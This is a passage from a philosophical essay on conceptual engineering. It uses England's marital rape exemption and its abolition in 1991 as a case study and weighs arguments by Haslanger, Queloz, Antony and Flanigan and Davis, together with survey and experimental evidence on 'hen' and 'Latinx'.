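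Women had no formal part in any of this. They could not vote in parliamentary elections or sit in Parliament until 1918, could not practise as barristers or solicitors until Parliament changed the law in 1919, and could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

The exemption made it almost impossible for a wife to complain in court that her husband had raped her. Rape meant intercourse without consent, and the law treated marriage as consent, so her refusal had no legal effect. She could accuse him of assault if he had hurt her, but that charge covered only the violence and not the intercourse. As late as 1986, in a case quoted on the legal site lagen.nu, Lord Justice O'Connor stated that a wife gives her consent for as long as the marriage lasts and "cannot unilaterally withdraw it".

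Many wives surely understood that their husbands had wronged them badly, even though they lacked a word that would make a police officer or a judge treat it as that kind of wrong. Fricker's idea covers both making sense of an experience and communicating it to others, and this case fits the second part better.

Equal votes did not quickly end the exemption. In 1976 Parliament enacted a definition of rape as "unlawful" intercourse without consent, and lawyers took "unlawful" to mean outside marriage. The Criminal Law Revision Committee then reviewed the sexual offences. The newspaper Press (1980) described its members as mostly lawyers and judges. In 1984 the committee decided, by a narrow majority, against extending rape to all married couples. A minister set out its main reasons in Hansard's *Rape in Marriage*, part of the official record of Parliament:

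- Within marriage, the act would be of a different character.
- Investigation and prosecution would be very difficult.
- Prosecutors could charge the husband with other offences.

Anyone could raise the practical points about prosecution and other charges, whatever they thought rape was, but the claim about the character of the act relies on the disputed concept to defend that concept. The government had no plans to legislate. In February 1990 the same minister was still citing the committee, and added that the question raised issues about the nature of marriage that went beyond the criminal law (Hansard 1990).

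By then the case that ended the exemption had begun. In October 1989 a woman left her husband, took their son to her parents' house, and left a letter saying she meant to seek a divorce. Three weeks later the husband forced his way into the house and tried to have intercourse with her against her will, squeezing her neck with both hands. The trial judge at Leicester ruled that he could be guilty of rape, because by leaving home she had made clear that she was withdrawing the consent she gave when she married. This reasoning protected wives who had moved out, but Hale's idea still applied to those who had not. The husband pleaded guilty to attempted rape and assault, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

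The Court of Appeal could have dismissed the husband's appeal on the trial judge's reasoning. ObiterJ (2019), in *Notable cases 6 R v R*, quotes the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lane, as saying that the court would have ruled against the husband on that ground even if Hale's rule had still been good law. Instead, in March 1991, the court rejected the rule altogether as an "anachronistic and offensive common law fiction". On 23 October 1991 five law lords, all men, unanimously agreed. Lord Keith reasoned that the common law can evolve as society changes, that marriage had become a partnership of equals, and that any reasonable person would now find the idea of irrevocable consent unacceptable. The case summary *H has no right to sexual intercourse with W* says the law lords also treated the word "unlawful" in the 1976 definition as having no effect. Scotland's highest criminal court had reached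 a similar result in 1989.

Most people who had formally considered the question seem to have welcomed the outcome. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was already consulting on the exemption. Statewatch's *Rape in marriage* reports that of some 80 groups and individuals who responded, 68 wanted to abolish it and 10 opposed abolition. The objections concerned who had made the change. Giles (1992), in *Judicial Law-Making in the Criminal Courts*, argued that the courts had exceeded their legitimate powers. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether the change meant retrospective punishment, and said it had become "a reasonably foreseeable development of the law" (quoted in *Criminal Law Change not retrospective*). Parliament removed the word "unlawful" from the definition of rape in 1994. Some Commonwealth countries still have the exemption in whole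 or in part, according to the Human Dignity Trust.

The case supports the objection. Men made the rule when women could not vote, and it lasted for sixty-three years after women gained equal suffrage. But the case does not show that democracy was powerless, because Lord Keith relied on the changed status of wives, and legislation had brought about much of that change. It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to the concept of rape, since worries about prosecution also played a part, and Parliament could arguably have repealed the exemption without anyone adopting a new concept.

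### Queloz and Bieber's answer

Queloz and Bieber foresee this objection and call it the "counter-productivity worry". They want conceptual change to stay difficult because they fear what powerful people might do with other people's concepts. But if oppressive concepts are already widespread, keeping change difficult seems to bring about what they fear.

They answer that liberals have reason to want an oppressive concept gone, since its effects are unjust, but that adherents of the liberalism of fear worry most about someone abusing the power to decide which concepts people use. On this view, an oppressive concept is one result of abused power among others, and "hardly the worst".

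They also repeat their warning that those who gain from oppressive concepts would probably capture any new power over concepts and use it to prevent change. For most of the exemption's history, that warning looks right. The men running a ministry of concepts in 1800, most of whom would have been husbands or expected to be, might well have made Hale's rule official doctrine and taught it in schools. Nearly two centuries later, a committee mostly of lawyers and judges still voted narrowly to keep it. Yet in 1991 five men at the top of the same profession removed husbands' immunity, so powerful people do not always defend the concepts that favour people like them.

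Podosky draws the opposite lesson from the danger of capture. He argues in *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?* that revising concepts can serve justice only if reformers can deliberately spread a revised concept through a large community. Without that control, dominant groups may hijack the concept for their own ends. Podosky calls Queloz and Bieber's concern genuine but does not pursue it. Queloz and Bieber have the stronger position, because a group strong enough to hijack a word that nobody controls would probably also be strong enough to take over any body that controlled it.

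Their distinction between oppressive concepts and abuses of power is less convincing, though it is useful to someone designing institutions. A wife in 1950 whose refusal had no legal effect was already at the mercy of a stronger person whom the state declined to restrain, which is close to what Shklar feared. Judges and textbook writers had helped to put her there through their authority over the legal meaning of "rape", so her situation did not result from a lack of control over the concept.

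The law lords in 1991 did not need a new power either, since English judges had held authority over the common law for centuries and had used it to preserve the marital rape exemption. An argument against creating a power to enforce concepts does not settle how people who already have one should use it. Queloz and Bieber accept central control over concepts in the law, provided that it stays within its domain and that those who use it are accountable and open about what they are changing. The ruling meets these standards fairly well. It changed the criminal law without penalizing anyone for saying that a husband cannot rape his wife, and Lord Keith openly said that the law was changing with society. It was weakest on accountability, since voters could not remove a law lord, though Parliament could have passed an act to reverse the decision.

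Outside institutions like these, Queloz and Bieber leave reformers with persuasion, which allows a good deal. Campaigners were free to call forced sex in marriage "rape" long before any court did, and the argument against a ministry would not have stopped them. But spreading formal power widely does not remove the advantage Podosky describes, which a man can have over a woman in an ordinary conversation at work. Queloz and Bieber give a good reason not to build a ministry to correct this. Their answer leaves open how people should replace a bad concept when those it harms keep losing the argument about it, and how long those harmed should have to wait.

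## Who can say that a revised concept is better?

A wife who wanted English law to recognise rape in marriage had to persuade people who had learned from the law that there was no such thing. She faced what Haslanger calls the critical dilemma. She could argue from values they already held, but those values had grown up alongside the exemption for husbands, and a critic who relies only on local values may never escape the ideology that shaped them. If she appealed to other values instead, people could ask what right she had to impose them. The philosopher Axel Honneth warns that bringing in outside values risks paternalism or even despotism.

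A common response is immanent critique, which tries to show that an ideology fails on its own terms, for example by contradicting itself. But people can resolve a contradiction without giving up the ideology, as the imagined lawyer of 1750 did by deciding that wives consent at the wedding. The philosopher Robin Celikates gives critics the more modest task of removing whatever stops people from questioning their situation, so that they can find their own answers. Haslanger is sympathetic but thinks critics can also reach moral conclusions, such as that a particular practice is unjust.

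She answers that the dilemma wrongly separates critics from the people they speak about. The critic she has in mind belongs to a movement and takes part in the practice she criticises. Such a critic can draw on the different standards of the settings she moves between, such as work and home. A woman whose colleagues defer to her judgement all day may start to wonder why her husband makes every decision in the evening.

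This makes paternalism less of a worry when the woman speaks about her own marriage, but it is still a worry when she tells contented wives that they are oppressed, or when a philosopher defines "woman" for everyone.

### Justification, illumination and politics

Haslanger divides the critic's task into three problems. The justification problem is whether the critic has a sound complaint that a practice is harmful or unjust. The illumination problem is how to get others to see this, especially those the practice harms. The political problem is what everyone should do together about the complaint, and how they should decide.

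A complaint can be justified even if hardly anyone accepts it, as the wife's was for most of the exemption's history. People who agree that a complaint is justified can still disagree about the remedy, because nearly every remedy requires someone to give something up. Haslanger cites the political theorist Danielle Allen, who argues that in a democracy some citizens are always making sacrifices for others. Losing a vote is therefore not an injustice in itself, but a society is unjust when the same group keeps making the sacrifices.

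On this account, a justified critique gives the critic a pro tanto claim, meaning that others have a reason to reconsider the practice, but other reasons may outweigh it. Haslanger says such a claim is not "dispositive", so it does not settle what people must do. She takes no position on what would make the political process that follows legitimate. A reformer who is right about an injustice can therefore demand that others take her complaint seriously, but being right gives her no authority over them. Queloz and Bieber could accept this account.

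### The conditions on consciousness raising

Haslanger argues that people can arrive at a justified complaint through consciousness raising, in which they compare their experiences and come to see their situation in a new way. In 1974 a group of Black women in the United States, later the Combahee River Collective, began meeting because neither the civil rights movement nor the women's movement had given them a way to describe their lives. They discovered that other people had considered all of them ugly because they were smart, and coined the term "smart-ugly".

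Her other example is from a high school near Washington in 2019, where girls learned that male classmates had scored their looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls then went to the main office to protest, and the school held a long meeting where several of them described earlier harassment and abuse. The boy responsible for the list said afterwards that such talk was so normal he had lost sight of the consequences.

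A change of outlook like this is powerful and hard to reverse, and it feels authoritative whether or not it is correct. Haslanger therefore describes a process that the group should go through, though not always in this order:

1. Someone balks at a practice. So far this is only a dislike, like a child's objection to bedtime, and gives nobody else a reason to act.
2. She compares her experience with that of others in the same social position. They try to work out whether the trouble lies in her own behaviour, in one badly behaved person, or in how society treats their group. They need somewhere to talk where more powerful people will not correct them, and they have to guard against their own biases.
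3. The group tries out new words and ways of seeing, and forms a hypothesis about which practices cause the harm.
4. The members test the hypothesis against the evidence, including social science, and revise it if necessary.
5. They then make a moral claim, for example that the practice is unjust.

### A movement that believes something false

Haslanger recognises that this sort of process can go wrong, and gives neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination as examples. The second group is the better test, because its members may be kind people with real troubles. Suppose a mother notices the first signs of autism in her son soon after his measles vaccination, and her doctor dismisses her concern. She finds other parents with the same story, and they begin to meet without doctors present. They call their children "vaccine-injured", a term that finally helps them make sense of what has happened,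 and they conclude that the vaccine causes autism.

These parents have done the first three things on the list about as well as the Combahee women did, but they fail at the fourth. Large studies have found that vaccinated children are no more likely to develop autism than other children, and signs of autism often first appear at around the age when children have the vaccine. Haslanger says that nobody needs to honour a demand that rests on claims the evidence refutes. The parents will probably never accept the refutation, but that is a problem of illumination and does not justify their complaint.

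So the conditions lead to the right answer, but only because they require the group to test the hypothesis, which it is poorly placed to do. The privacy that lets people speak freely about racism also excludes the doctor who could have corrected the parents. Haslanger adds that sound standards of inquiry are not simply the ones the dominant culture recommends, and the parents would make the same point about official medicine. She wants groups to be guided by both good empirical research and their members' lived experience, but here the two conflict. She admits that her argument is seriously incomplete until she can say what makes an inquiry objective.

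Evidence also helps less in choosing concepts than in identifying causes. A researcher can find out whether the bank's lending rule excludes more Black applicants than white ones, but no study can show that the word "racist" ought to cover the rule. Haslanger accepts that some claims are irreducibly moral, and says the best anyone can do is weigh all the considerations together. Weighing them could well justify a complaint against the bank, but it would do less to justify a particular definition of racism, because people can make the same complaint using several definitions.

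### Good intentions

The parents sincerely want to protect children, but Marques (2020) warns in *Amelioration vs Perversion* that good purposes do not make a revision an improvement. She quotes a Soviet citizen who put aside doubts about the Five Year Plan in the belief that "we were building something great". She calls a revision that corrupts a word's meaning a "perversion" and defines the term in two ways.

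On the causal definition, a perversion is an attempt to hijack language in a way that makes people worse off. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new concept, so this definition is hard to apply in advance. Marques recommends "defensive pessimism", which means expecting a revision to do harm, trying to work out how, and being ready to change the plan.

The other definition needs no forecast. A speaker perverts a word that carries approval by applying it to something that lacks the qualities that would earn the approval. For instance, the Soviet Union held what it called free elections, but voting was compulsory, and each voter received a ballot already filled in with one name for each office and put it in the box in full view. Officials' use of the phrase made anyone who criticised the ritual seem to be against free elections, and it took away the words people needed to say what was wrong.

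That example is easy because people widely agree about what makes an election free. In the dispute over same-sex marriage, each side could use the definition against the other. An opponent could say that reformers have given an honoured name to unions that lack the qualities it honours. A supporter could reply that it honours love and commitment, which these couples have. The definition clarifies their disagreement but can't resolve it. Marques is also unsure about redefining race as a social position, as Haslanger does, because nobody knows whether this would make society fairer or fix people more firmly in racial identities.

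Shields's idea of conceptual domination, the self-interested use of institutions to impose a concept, concerns the reformer's motives instead. A corporate executive who wants the law to treat spending money as speech may not care what speech really is, so arguments about the best view of speech will not change his mind. An inquirer will give up a definition when critics show it is wrong, and *Conceptual Domination* gives Haslanger's change of mind about "woman" as an example. In later work, Shields advises philosophers to check, before revising a concept, whether officials or others regularly impose it on people. These are useful ways to judge whom to trust, but the parents who blame vaccines are sincere, and a self-interested lobbyist may still propose a good concept.

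### Why accept somebody else's concept?

People need a reason to adopt a concept even when it is harmless and the reformer proposing it is sincere. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (2022), Matthieu Queloz asks why people should let a new or revised concept guide what they think and do. He calls this the authority problem.

Greater precision or consistency is usually not a good enough reason to revise a concept. Queloz borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone who wants to cut bread asks for a bread knife and gets a razor blade because it is sharper. Ronald Dworkin's proposal to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality is a political example. Bernard Williams objected that people can lose some liberty even when a political decision is just. A landowner who has to sell a field for a new hospital has lost something, and it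 would be disrespectful to tell him that he has misunderstood the word "liberty". It would also be unwise, because a democracy depends on the consent of those who lose out from its decisions.

Queloz argues that a concept has authority for people to the extent that it serves concerns (needs, interests, projects and aspirations) they would still endorse after critical reflection. A reformer should be able to tell them what they care about and show that thinking in the new terms would help them get it. Doing so gives them a pro tanto reason to adopt the concept.

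For example, the structural concept of racism draws attention to the lending rule that keeps a family from getting the mortgage they want. A manager deciding which employees to discipline needs to know who is at fault, so the individual concept is more useful there. Queloz accepts that a concept can have authority for one group but not another without either being mistaken. A reformer who wants everybody to adopt a concept therefore has to show that it serves more than her own side's concerns. Queloz thinks people in a divided society may, for instance, share an interest in having concepts that help them deal fairly with those who want different things.

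Oppression may also give people concerns. Queloz discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society, who has some reason to pay attention to the concept of a "real man" because his safety depends on seeming to be one. But the concept frustrates other things he cares about, such as living authentically, so he may follow it only where he is in danger. Queloz also excludes concerns that people would drop if they learned how they had acquired them.

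That deals with simple manipulation, but not with the lawyer of 1750, whose reflection made him more confident that a husband could not rape his wife. Queloz acknowledges that it is hard to say what should count as proper reflection, and sets the problem aside. His account explains what a reformer has to show, but where ideology is strong, people may reflect carefully and still reject a concept that would serve them better.

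### Objections on the reformers' own terms

Bogardus (2019), in *Some Internal Problems with Revisionary Gender Concepts*, argues that attempts to revise "woman" fail by their proponents' own standards. One target is Jenkins's account of gender identity, on which a person has a female gender identity if she considers enough norms of femininity relevant to her. For example, a woman may know that society expects her to shave her legs and consider this expectation relevant to her even though she ignores it.

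Bogardus asks whom these norms are about. If they are about women in Haslanger's sense, a trans woman whom everyone sees as a man would be mistaken to think they are about her. If they are about adult human females, a trans woman who does not believe she is biologically female would also be mistaken. And if they are about women in Jenkins's own sense, the definition is circular.

A defender of Jenkins could say that someone may feel answerable to a norm without believing that it is about people like her. Bogardus replies that he is slightly aware of transgressing norms for women, so the account would have to require a stronger feeling than his to exclude him. He thinks any stronger version would again require the mistaken belief. That doesn't seem to follow, because a trans woman could feel such norms intensely all her life without any false belief about whom other people mean them for.

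He also gives a new argument for the charge that ameliorative analysis changes the subject. If he named his daughter Anscombe, he could truthfully say "Anscombe is not a famous philosopher" without contradicting people who use the name for the philosopher and say that she is famous. Similarly, a reformer who knowingly gives "woman" a new meaning no longer contradicts people who use the old one, and so cannot tell them that they are wrong about who is a woman. Bogardus also doesn't think that keeping the word's central functions, as Haslanger requires, is enough to keep the subject the same. He points out that the concept of a germ replaced the concept of miasma, or bad air, in explaining cholera, yet germs are not miasma.

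Reformers have several replies:

- In a talk for the Conceptual Engineering Online Seminar in 2022, Haslanger and Stephen Yablo suggested that words can evolve somewhat as songs do, so that improving one need not change its meaning.
- David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree about which meaning is better. Two officials with different definitions of torture do so when they argue over whether waterboarding is torture.
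- Queloz says that people want reformers to stay on the same subject mainly because they want the new concept to serve the concerns they already have. If it does, a change of subject may not matter.

A reformer who relies on either of the last two replies accepts that the subject may change. She can still say that her opponents use a worse concept, but she can no longer say that they are wrong about what "woman" now means.

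The most general objection is that the method is circular. Reformers want the concept of a woman that would best serve feminism, but nobody can say what feminism is for without some idea of who women are. Bogardus compares this to asking people to define "blarg" in whatever way would best help the blargs. If reformers start from the ordinary concept, which he takes to be "adult human female", he doubts that they would arrive at a definition that includes trans women. He offers this argument as a request for clarification and says there may be an answer.

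In her later work, Haslanger holds that people can recognise particular injustices before they have a theory of justice. If so, reformers could start without a finished definition of "woman". They could listen to complaints from particular people, including trans women, and ask which concept would help to explain what is happening to them. They would still have to decide whose complaints belong together, and people who disagree about how to define "woman" will disagree about that too.

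### Changing words and laws instead

Louise Antony's *Politics, Words, and Concepts* (Royal Institute of Philosophy, 2024) argues that amelioration is both impossible and undesirable. Antony is a feminist who became politically active in the early 1970s. She agrees with Haslanger that gender is a hierarchy that justice requires people to dismantle, and that oppression is a matter of physical and social conditions as well as beliefs. But she thinks activists can fight this hierarchy with the concepts they already have, as her generation did.

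Antony's argument that concepts cannot be revised relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner language, which they have before they learn to speak. In this theory, concepts are the words of the inner language, and what they refer to is a fact that thinkers do not control. Someone who tried to change the concept of a woman would have to use the old concept to state the change, and Antony thinks the resulting thought would be incoherent. She suspects that the concept already picks out people by their social role. If it does, those who deny that trans women are women are mistaken, like people who once thought that whales were fish. If it picks out biological females, reformers cannot change that.

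She argues that amelioration is undesirable because it would make an important discovery trivial. If "woman" meant someone in a subordinate position, "women are subordinate" would be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried."

But Antony thinks that people can change words, and that legislators can do so overnight. Some legislators have redefined "marriage" to include same-sex couples. American states gradually removed husbands' exemption from their rape laws, and a law could stipulate that "woman" includes trans women. Reforms like these can change what people do, though they do not change anyone's opinions.

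The claim that conceptual engineering is impossible depends heavily on this theory of concepts. Haslanger remarks that debates about the claim are confusing because the two sides start from such different accounts of what a concept is. On her account, a concept is a set of abilities, and people can improve their abilities. Most reformers also don't need what Antony rules out, because they want to attach a different concept to an existing word, and Antony agrees that people can do that.

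Haslanger's definition makes "women are subordinate" trivial, but feminists can still express the discovery behind it with the informative claim that nearly all adult females are women in her sense.

Antony's doubt about whether anyone needs revised concepts is harder to answer. A campaigner can say that the lending rule keeps Black families out of decent housing and that the bank should scrap it, without calling it racist. Dror (2026), in *What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?*, likewise argues that reformers tend to overstate how much social change depends on conceptual change. Dror adds that they often fail to explain plausibly how a revised concept would take hold in an unjust world, and that their attention to meanings can distract from what justice requires. Dror concludes that if philosophers practise amelioration at all, they should use it to criticise ideology.

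But lawmakers seldom redefine a word until someone has convinced them that something is wrong. On Antony's view, the term "sexual harassment" merely abbreviated thoughts that women could already have. Even so, women who had each seen their boss's behaviour as a private misfortune could use the term to recognise one another's complaints and take them to court.

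## What happens when reform of language comes from above?

Antony thinks activists can manage without revised concepts. Flanigan and Davis go further in *Plain Language Politics* (2022), arguing that political reformers should stop proposing them because ameliorative analysis in politics is counterproductive, inegalitarian and disrespectful.

The first charge begins with a dilemma. A revised concept close to what people already mean will change little, and one far from it will not catch on, because speakers need some shared understanding of a word before they accept a correction to it. Flanigan and Davis think that when concepts have changed, the changes have mostly followed social changes already under way. But the dilemma leaves out concepts that are close enough to understand and different enough to matter. For example, most people could see at once what marriage between two men would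 be, and whether the law allowed it made a great difference.

Flanigan and Davis also predict that reformers will provoke resistance. People tend to oppose ideas they associate with the other political party, even ones they might otherwise accept. Moral language makes opponents less willing to compromise. Someone who thinks of himself as a decent citizen may hear a wider definition of "racism" as an accusation. The research behind this prediction is mostly about partisanship in general, so it does not show how often revised concepts provoke resistance.

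The charge of inequality is that educated and well-connected people have far more chance than others to change what words mean. Philosophers who plan how to implement new meanings count on this. Nimtz, for example, looks for a group whose lead most speakers will follow. Less educated people may also miss meanings that seem obvious to their critics. Flanigan and Davis cite research in which coded racial messages increased hostility only among white Americans with college degrees. Later work they mention found a response only among racially resentful white liberals, so the role of education is uncertain.

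On this view, reformers show disrespect when they treat a competent speaker who disagrees with them as if she did not understand her own language.

### Betty and James

Flanigan and Davis imagine James, a young graduate, and Betty, who did not go to college. Betty mentions that an illegal immigrant from Guatemala cleaned her gutters, and James tells her that "no human is illegal." Betty does not want a pointless argument about immigration, so she decides to avoid the phrase "illegal immigrant." Later she describes her hairdresser, Angeline, as a very nice transgender woman. James says she should just call Angeline a woman. Betty makes another mental note, though it still seems to her that there is a difference.

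James has changed Betty's words but not her concepts. Because he no longer hears the phrases he dislikes, he may believe he has persuaded her. He then has no reason to find out what she thinks about immigration, and she never gets to challenge his view of it.

This is a good objection to James, but a reformer doesn't have to behave like him. He never explains what is wrong with Betty's phrases, and he makes it awkward for her to disagree. The example also leaves out Angeline, who may prefer that people call her a woman, whatever they privately think.

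### Married women's property

A reformer could reply that wives gained protection from rape by their husbands partly because people came to use "rape" differently. Flanigan and Davis answer by pointing to the end of coverture, the rule that denied married women property of their own. Campaigners drew attention to the harm it did to widowed mothers, and told men that they might keep property from their creditors if they could transfer it to their wives. On this account, ordinary persuasion ended coverture without anyone having to revise the concept of property, marriage or women.

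The same patriarchal institutions had produced both coverture and the exemption for husbands. Flanigan and Davis infer that reformers could have outlawed rape in marriage without changing what "rape" meant, for example by defining a new category of wrong that covered husbands who force their wives to have sex.

The history is less clear than they suggest. English lawyers had described husband and wife as one person in law, so letting a wife own property separately arguably did change the legal concept of marriage, even if campaigners never put it that way. The two reforms also affected men's interests differently. A husband in debt could gain from his wife's property rights, but he gained nothing from her being able to prosecute him for rape. England gave married women control of their property in 1882 but kept the marital rape exemption until 1991. Persuasion in familiar terms may work best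 when the people with power have something to gain.

A separate offence would still have required a new concept, though not a revision of the existing one. Wives would also have heard in court that what their husbands had done was not rape.

### Arguing in shared words

Flanigan and Davis recommend that people argue for reforms in words whose meaning their opponents already share. They give a procedure:

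1. Identify the concept that people dispute.
2. Stop using it, at least when speaking to people who understand it differently.
3. Make the same point in words that both sides understand alike.
4. State any moral judgement openly.

A campaigner already argues this way if she openly calls the bank's lending rule unjust without calling it racist. Flanigan and Davis apply the procedure to slogans from left and right. Under it, people who say "life begins at conception" should instead say they want to restrict abortion because early fetuses have moral status. People who say "trans women are women" should instead say that officials ought to include trans women wherever they include other women.

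The bank's critic loses little by this, but a trans woman may lose something, because she may be using the slogan both to say who she is and to demand something of officials.

Flanigan and Davis admit that plain-language debates may be more likely to reflect the injustices of the status quo, and may favour powerful speakers in a different way. They quote Donaldo Macedo, who argued that standards of clarity belong to a particular class. Educated people who complain about Marxist jargon are often comfortable with euphemisms such as "collateral damage". Flanigan and Davis still think their approach carries less moral risk. That is doubtful for people who suffer hermeneutical injustice, because they may lack the shared words that the third step requires.

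### The Swedish pronoun "hen"

Flanigan and Davis say there is little evidence that revising concepts causes social change. Some of the best evidence that a reformed word can affect attitudes comes from Sweden, where "hen" is a gender-neutral alternative to "han" (he) and "hon" (she).

The Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" came only partly from above. The linguist Rolf Dunås suggested it in a newspaper in 1966, with no noticeable effect. According to *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, some LGBTQIA communities began using it in the early 2010s. In 2012 a children's book called its main character "hen", and its publishers and a feminist linguist wrote an article promoting the word, which started a heated national argument. The Swedish Academy included it in the 2015 edition of its glossary, the unofficial standard for the language. *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun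 in a natural gender language* (Gustafsson Sendén, Bäck and Lindqvist, 2015) reports that public authorities could choose whether to use it and that very few did. Even so, attitudes became more favourable between 2012 and 2015, and *What do they mean?*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, notes that they changed faster than people's own usage.

Tavits and Pérez (2019), in *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, tested whether using "hen" affects what people think. In their first two experiments, 315 and 1,840 Swedish adults described a picture of an androgynous figure walking a dog. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write "han", "hon" or "hen". Everyone then continued a story about somebody who wanted to run for office, and gave that person a first name.

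People who had written "hen" were more likely to choose a non-male name than those who had written "han". Writing "hon" also made this more likely, and its effect was stronger than that of "hen" in the larger experiment. People who chose non-male names also knew of more female politicians, more strongly preferred women in political posts, and felt more warmly towards gay and transgender people.

The effect on names is convincing because participants were randomly assigned their pronouns. The evidence that names affect attitudes is weaker, because participants chose the names themselves, and someone who already wanted more women in parliament might more readily imagine a female candidate. In the main text, Tavits and Pérez report effects on attitudes only through the names. Even if both links are causal, multiplying them gives a small effect. In the larger experiment, using "hen" would improve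 feelings towards gay and transgender people by about 0.07 standard deviations and shift the preference for women in politics by less than one percent of the scale.

A third experiment, with 1,238 people, tested whether participants were giving answers they thought others would approve of. They listed the names that came to mind when they heard one of the pronouns, and half had only 15 seconds. The time limit made no reliable difference, which suggests that the associations were fairly automatic. About 32 percent of the names given for "hen" were unisex, compared with 1 percent for "han".

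None of this shows how long the effects last, or how "hen" affected opinion when it was new and Swedes were still arguing about it. *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (2019), by the same two researchers, describes an experiment with 1,200 people who spoke both Estonian and Russian. Those who answered in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, expressed more liberal views about gender equality. But there was some evidence that such effects weaken when people have social norms in mind, as they probably do during a public argument over a word.

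### Resistance to "Latinx"

In the United States, "Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Hispanic". In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,078 Hispanic adults in November 2023, 47 percent had heard of the word, up from 23 percent in 2019, but only 4 percent had used it to describe themselves, compared with 3 percent in 2019 (Noé-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024, *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019*). Among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, 13 percent had used it to describe themselves.

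In 2023, 75 percent of those who knew the word thought people should not use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, up from 65 percent in 2019. Twice as many people had heard of it by 2023, so the rise may have come from newcomers who disliked it from the start rather than from people changing their minds. Not everyone who rejected the word felt strongly about it. Of those who knew it, 36 percent called its wider use a bad thing and 38 percent called it neither good nor bad.

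Perhaps people would like the word "Latinx" better if someone explained it. *Could Opposition to Gender-Neutral Language Become a Wedge Issue?* (Reich and Long, 2024) reports an August 2022 survey of 1,333 Americans of all backgrounds. A randomly chosen half first read a sentence explaining that "Latinx" describes people of Latin American or Spanish ancestry without specifying gender.

| Opinion of "Latinx" | No explanation | With explanation |
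| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 19.4% | 23.8% |
| Oppose | 19.4% | 33% |
| Undecided | 61.3% | about 43% |

The explanation helped people make up their minds, and most of them decided against the word. This is discouraging for reformers, but the consultation Kitsik demands allows people to refuse a proposal once they understand it.

Disliking "Latinx" did not seem to turn people against the politicians associated with it. Opponents of the word rated President Biden lower overall, but those who were Democrats, Hispanic or Black did not. Reich and Long conclude that the issue had little potential to split Democratic voters.

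d'Urso and Roman (2024), in *The X Factor*, tested the political cost more directly in seven experiments. They found that Democratic politicians who said "Latinx" lost support among Latinos who might otherwise have backed them but did not want to include LGBTQ people in Latino identity. CommonWealth Beacon's *Study finds use of gender neutral Latinx by Democratic pols* reports that the loss came from this group and did not reflect a broader reaction against the new term. If so, they had understood the word well enough and objected to its purpose.

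Some people may also oppose a reform because they benefit from the fight itself, a motive that *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* distinguishes from dislike of the reform's effects. On her first day in office in 2023, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas banned "Latinx" from state documents, which was itself a change in language from above. Reich and Long think she saw a chance to win over Hispanic voters.

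### New words and revised concepts

These studies measure how people respond to new words, not whether their concepts have changed. Someone can reject "Latinx" and still believe that nonbinary people belong fully to the Latino community, while someone else, like Betty, may use the word only to avoid an argument. According to *Beyond She and He*, Swedes use "hen" for people whose gender they don't know or want to conceal, and for nonbinary people. So two Swedes could both say "hen" every day even if only one of them thinks there are more than two genders.

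The studies also provide little evidence about attaching a revised concept to an old word, as reformers want to do with "woman" and "racism". Researchers could test this by asking people whether the bank's lending rule and a range of other cases are racist, showing some participants arguments for the structural concept, and asking everyone again months later.

There are reasons to expect more trouble with old words than with new ones. Gibbons, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, argues that reform is especially likely to backfire when a revised concept competes with the existing one for the same word. He describes several ways it can go wrong:

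- Listeners may misunderstand. A philosopher who defends a carefully defined "neoliberalism" will find that people credit her with the views of everyone else who goes by that name.
- Opponents may exploit the concept. "Disinformation" is useful for separating deliberate falsehoods from mistakes, but politicians can also use it to smear a critic who is telling the truth.
- Reformers may lose credibility. If students say that a visiting speaker traumatised them, people who use "trauma" more narrowly may take them less seriously the next time, even when they describe something everyone would call traumatic.

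Good intentions do not prevent any of this. David Chalmers has suggested that a new concept can gain prestige from an old word, but Gibbons replies that political words often have bad reputations. He does not conclude that reformers should give up, because doing nothing can sometimes be worse, small communities may be easier to persuade, and philosophers can study past campaigns before starting their own. He describes these risks but does not estimate how often they occur.

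### Who wrote the existing vocabulary?

Reformers can answer the charge of elitism by pointing to movements of ordinary people. Isern-Mas (2023) argues in *Implementing Conceptual Engineering* that social movements already change concepts successfully through what sociologists call collective action frames, such as "climate justice." These are sets of beliefs and meanings about what is wrong with a situation and how to change it, which motivate people to act. A frame is more likely to succeed if it is consistent, fits the evidence and has persuasive advocates. It also has to match people's central values, their experience and the stories of their culture.

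This shows that reform need not start with professors, and "hen" is a similar case. But some of Isern-Mas's other examples come from professional persuaders. The consultant Frank Luntz promoted "death tax" in place of "estate tax" to turn voters against it. She sees no objection to philosophers also exploiting how wording biases people's judgement, which is unlikely to reassure Flanigan and Davis. She also concedes that most of the successes she describes introduced new terms rather than revising old ones. That agrees with Gibbons and leaves open whether movements can revise existing terms in the way ameliorative philosophers want.

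Powerful people often shaped existing usage too. Flanigan and Davis themselves say that elite men shaped the old concept of rape. "Hispanic" is a milder example. WNYC Studios' *Inventing ‘Hispanic’* describes a time, not long ago, when Americans did not use the term for one national group. Noé-Bustamante and colleagues explain that it spread after the federal government adopted it and used it in surveys such as the 1980 census. By 2023, 81 percent of Hispanic adults preferred "Hispanic" or "Latino" as the group's name.

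So a word that officials promoted can later become majority usage, and people who defend it against "Latinx" may be defending an earlier reform from above. Elite origins therefore don't determine which of two words or concepts people should use. The complaint about James is different because it concerns how he treats Betty, and she would have the same complaint if he had corrected her for saying "Latinx".

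## Can a democratic procedure change concepts for the better?

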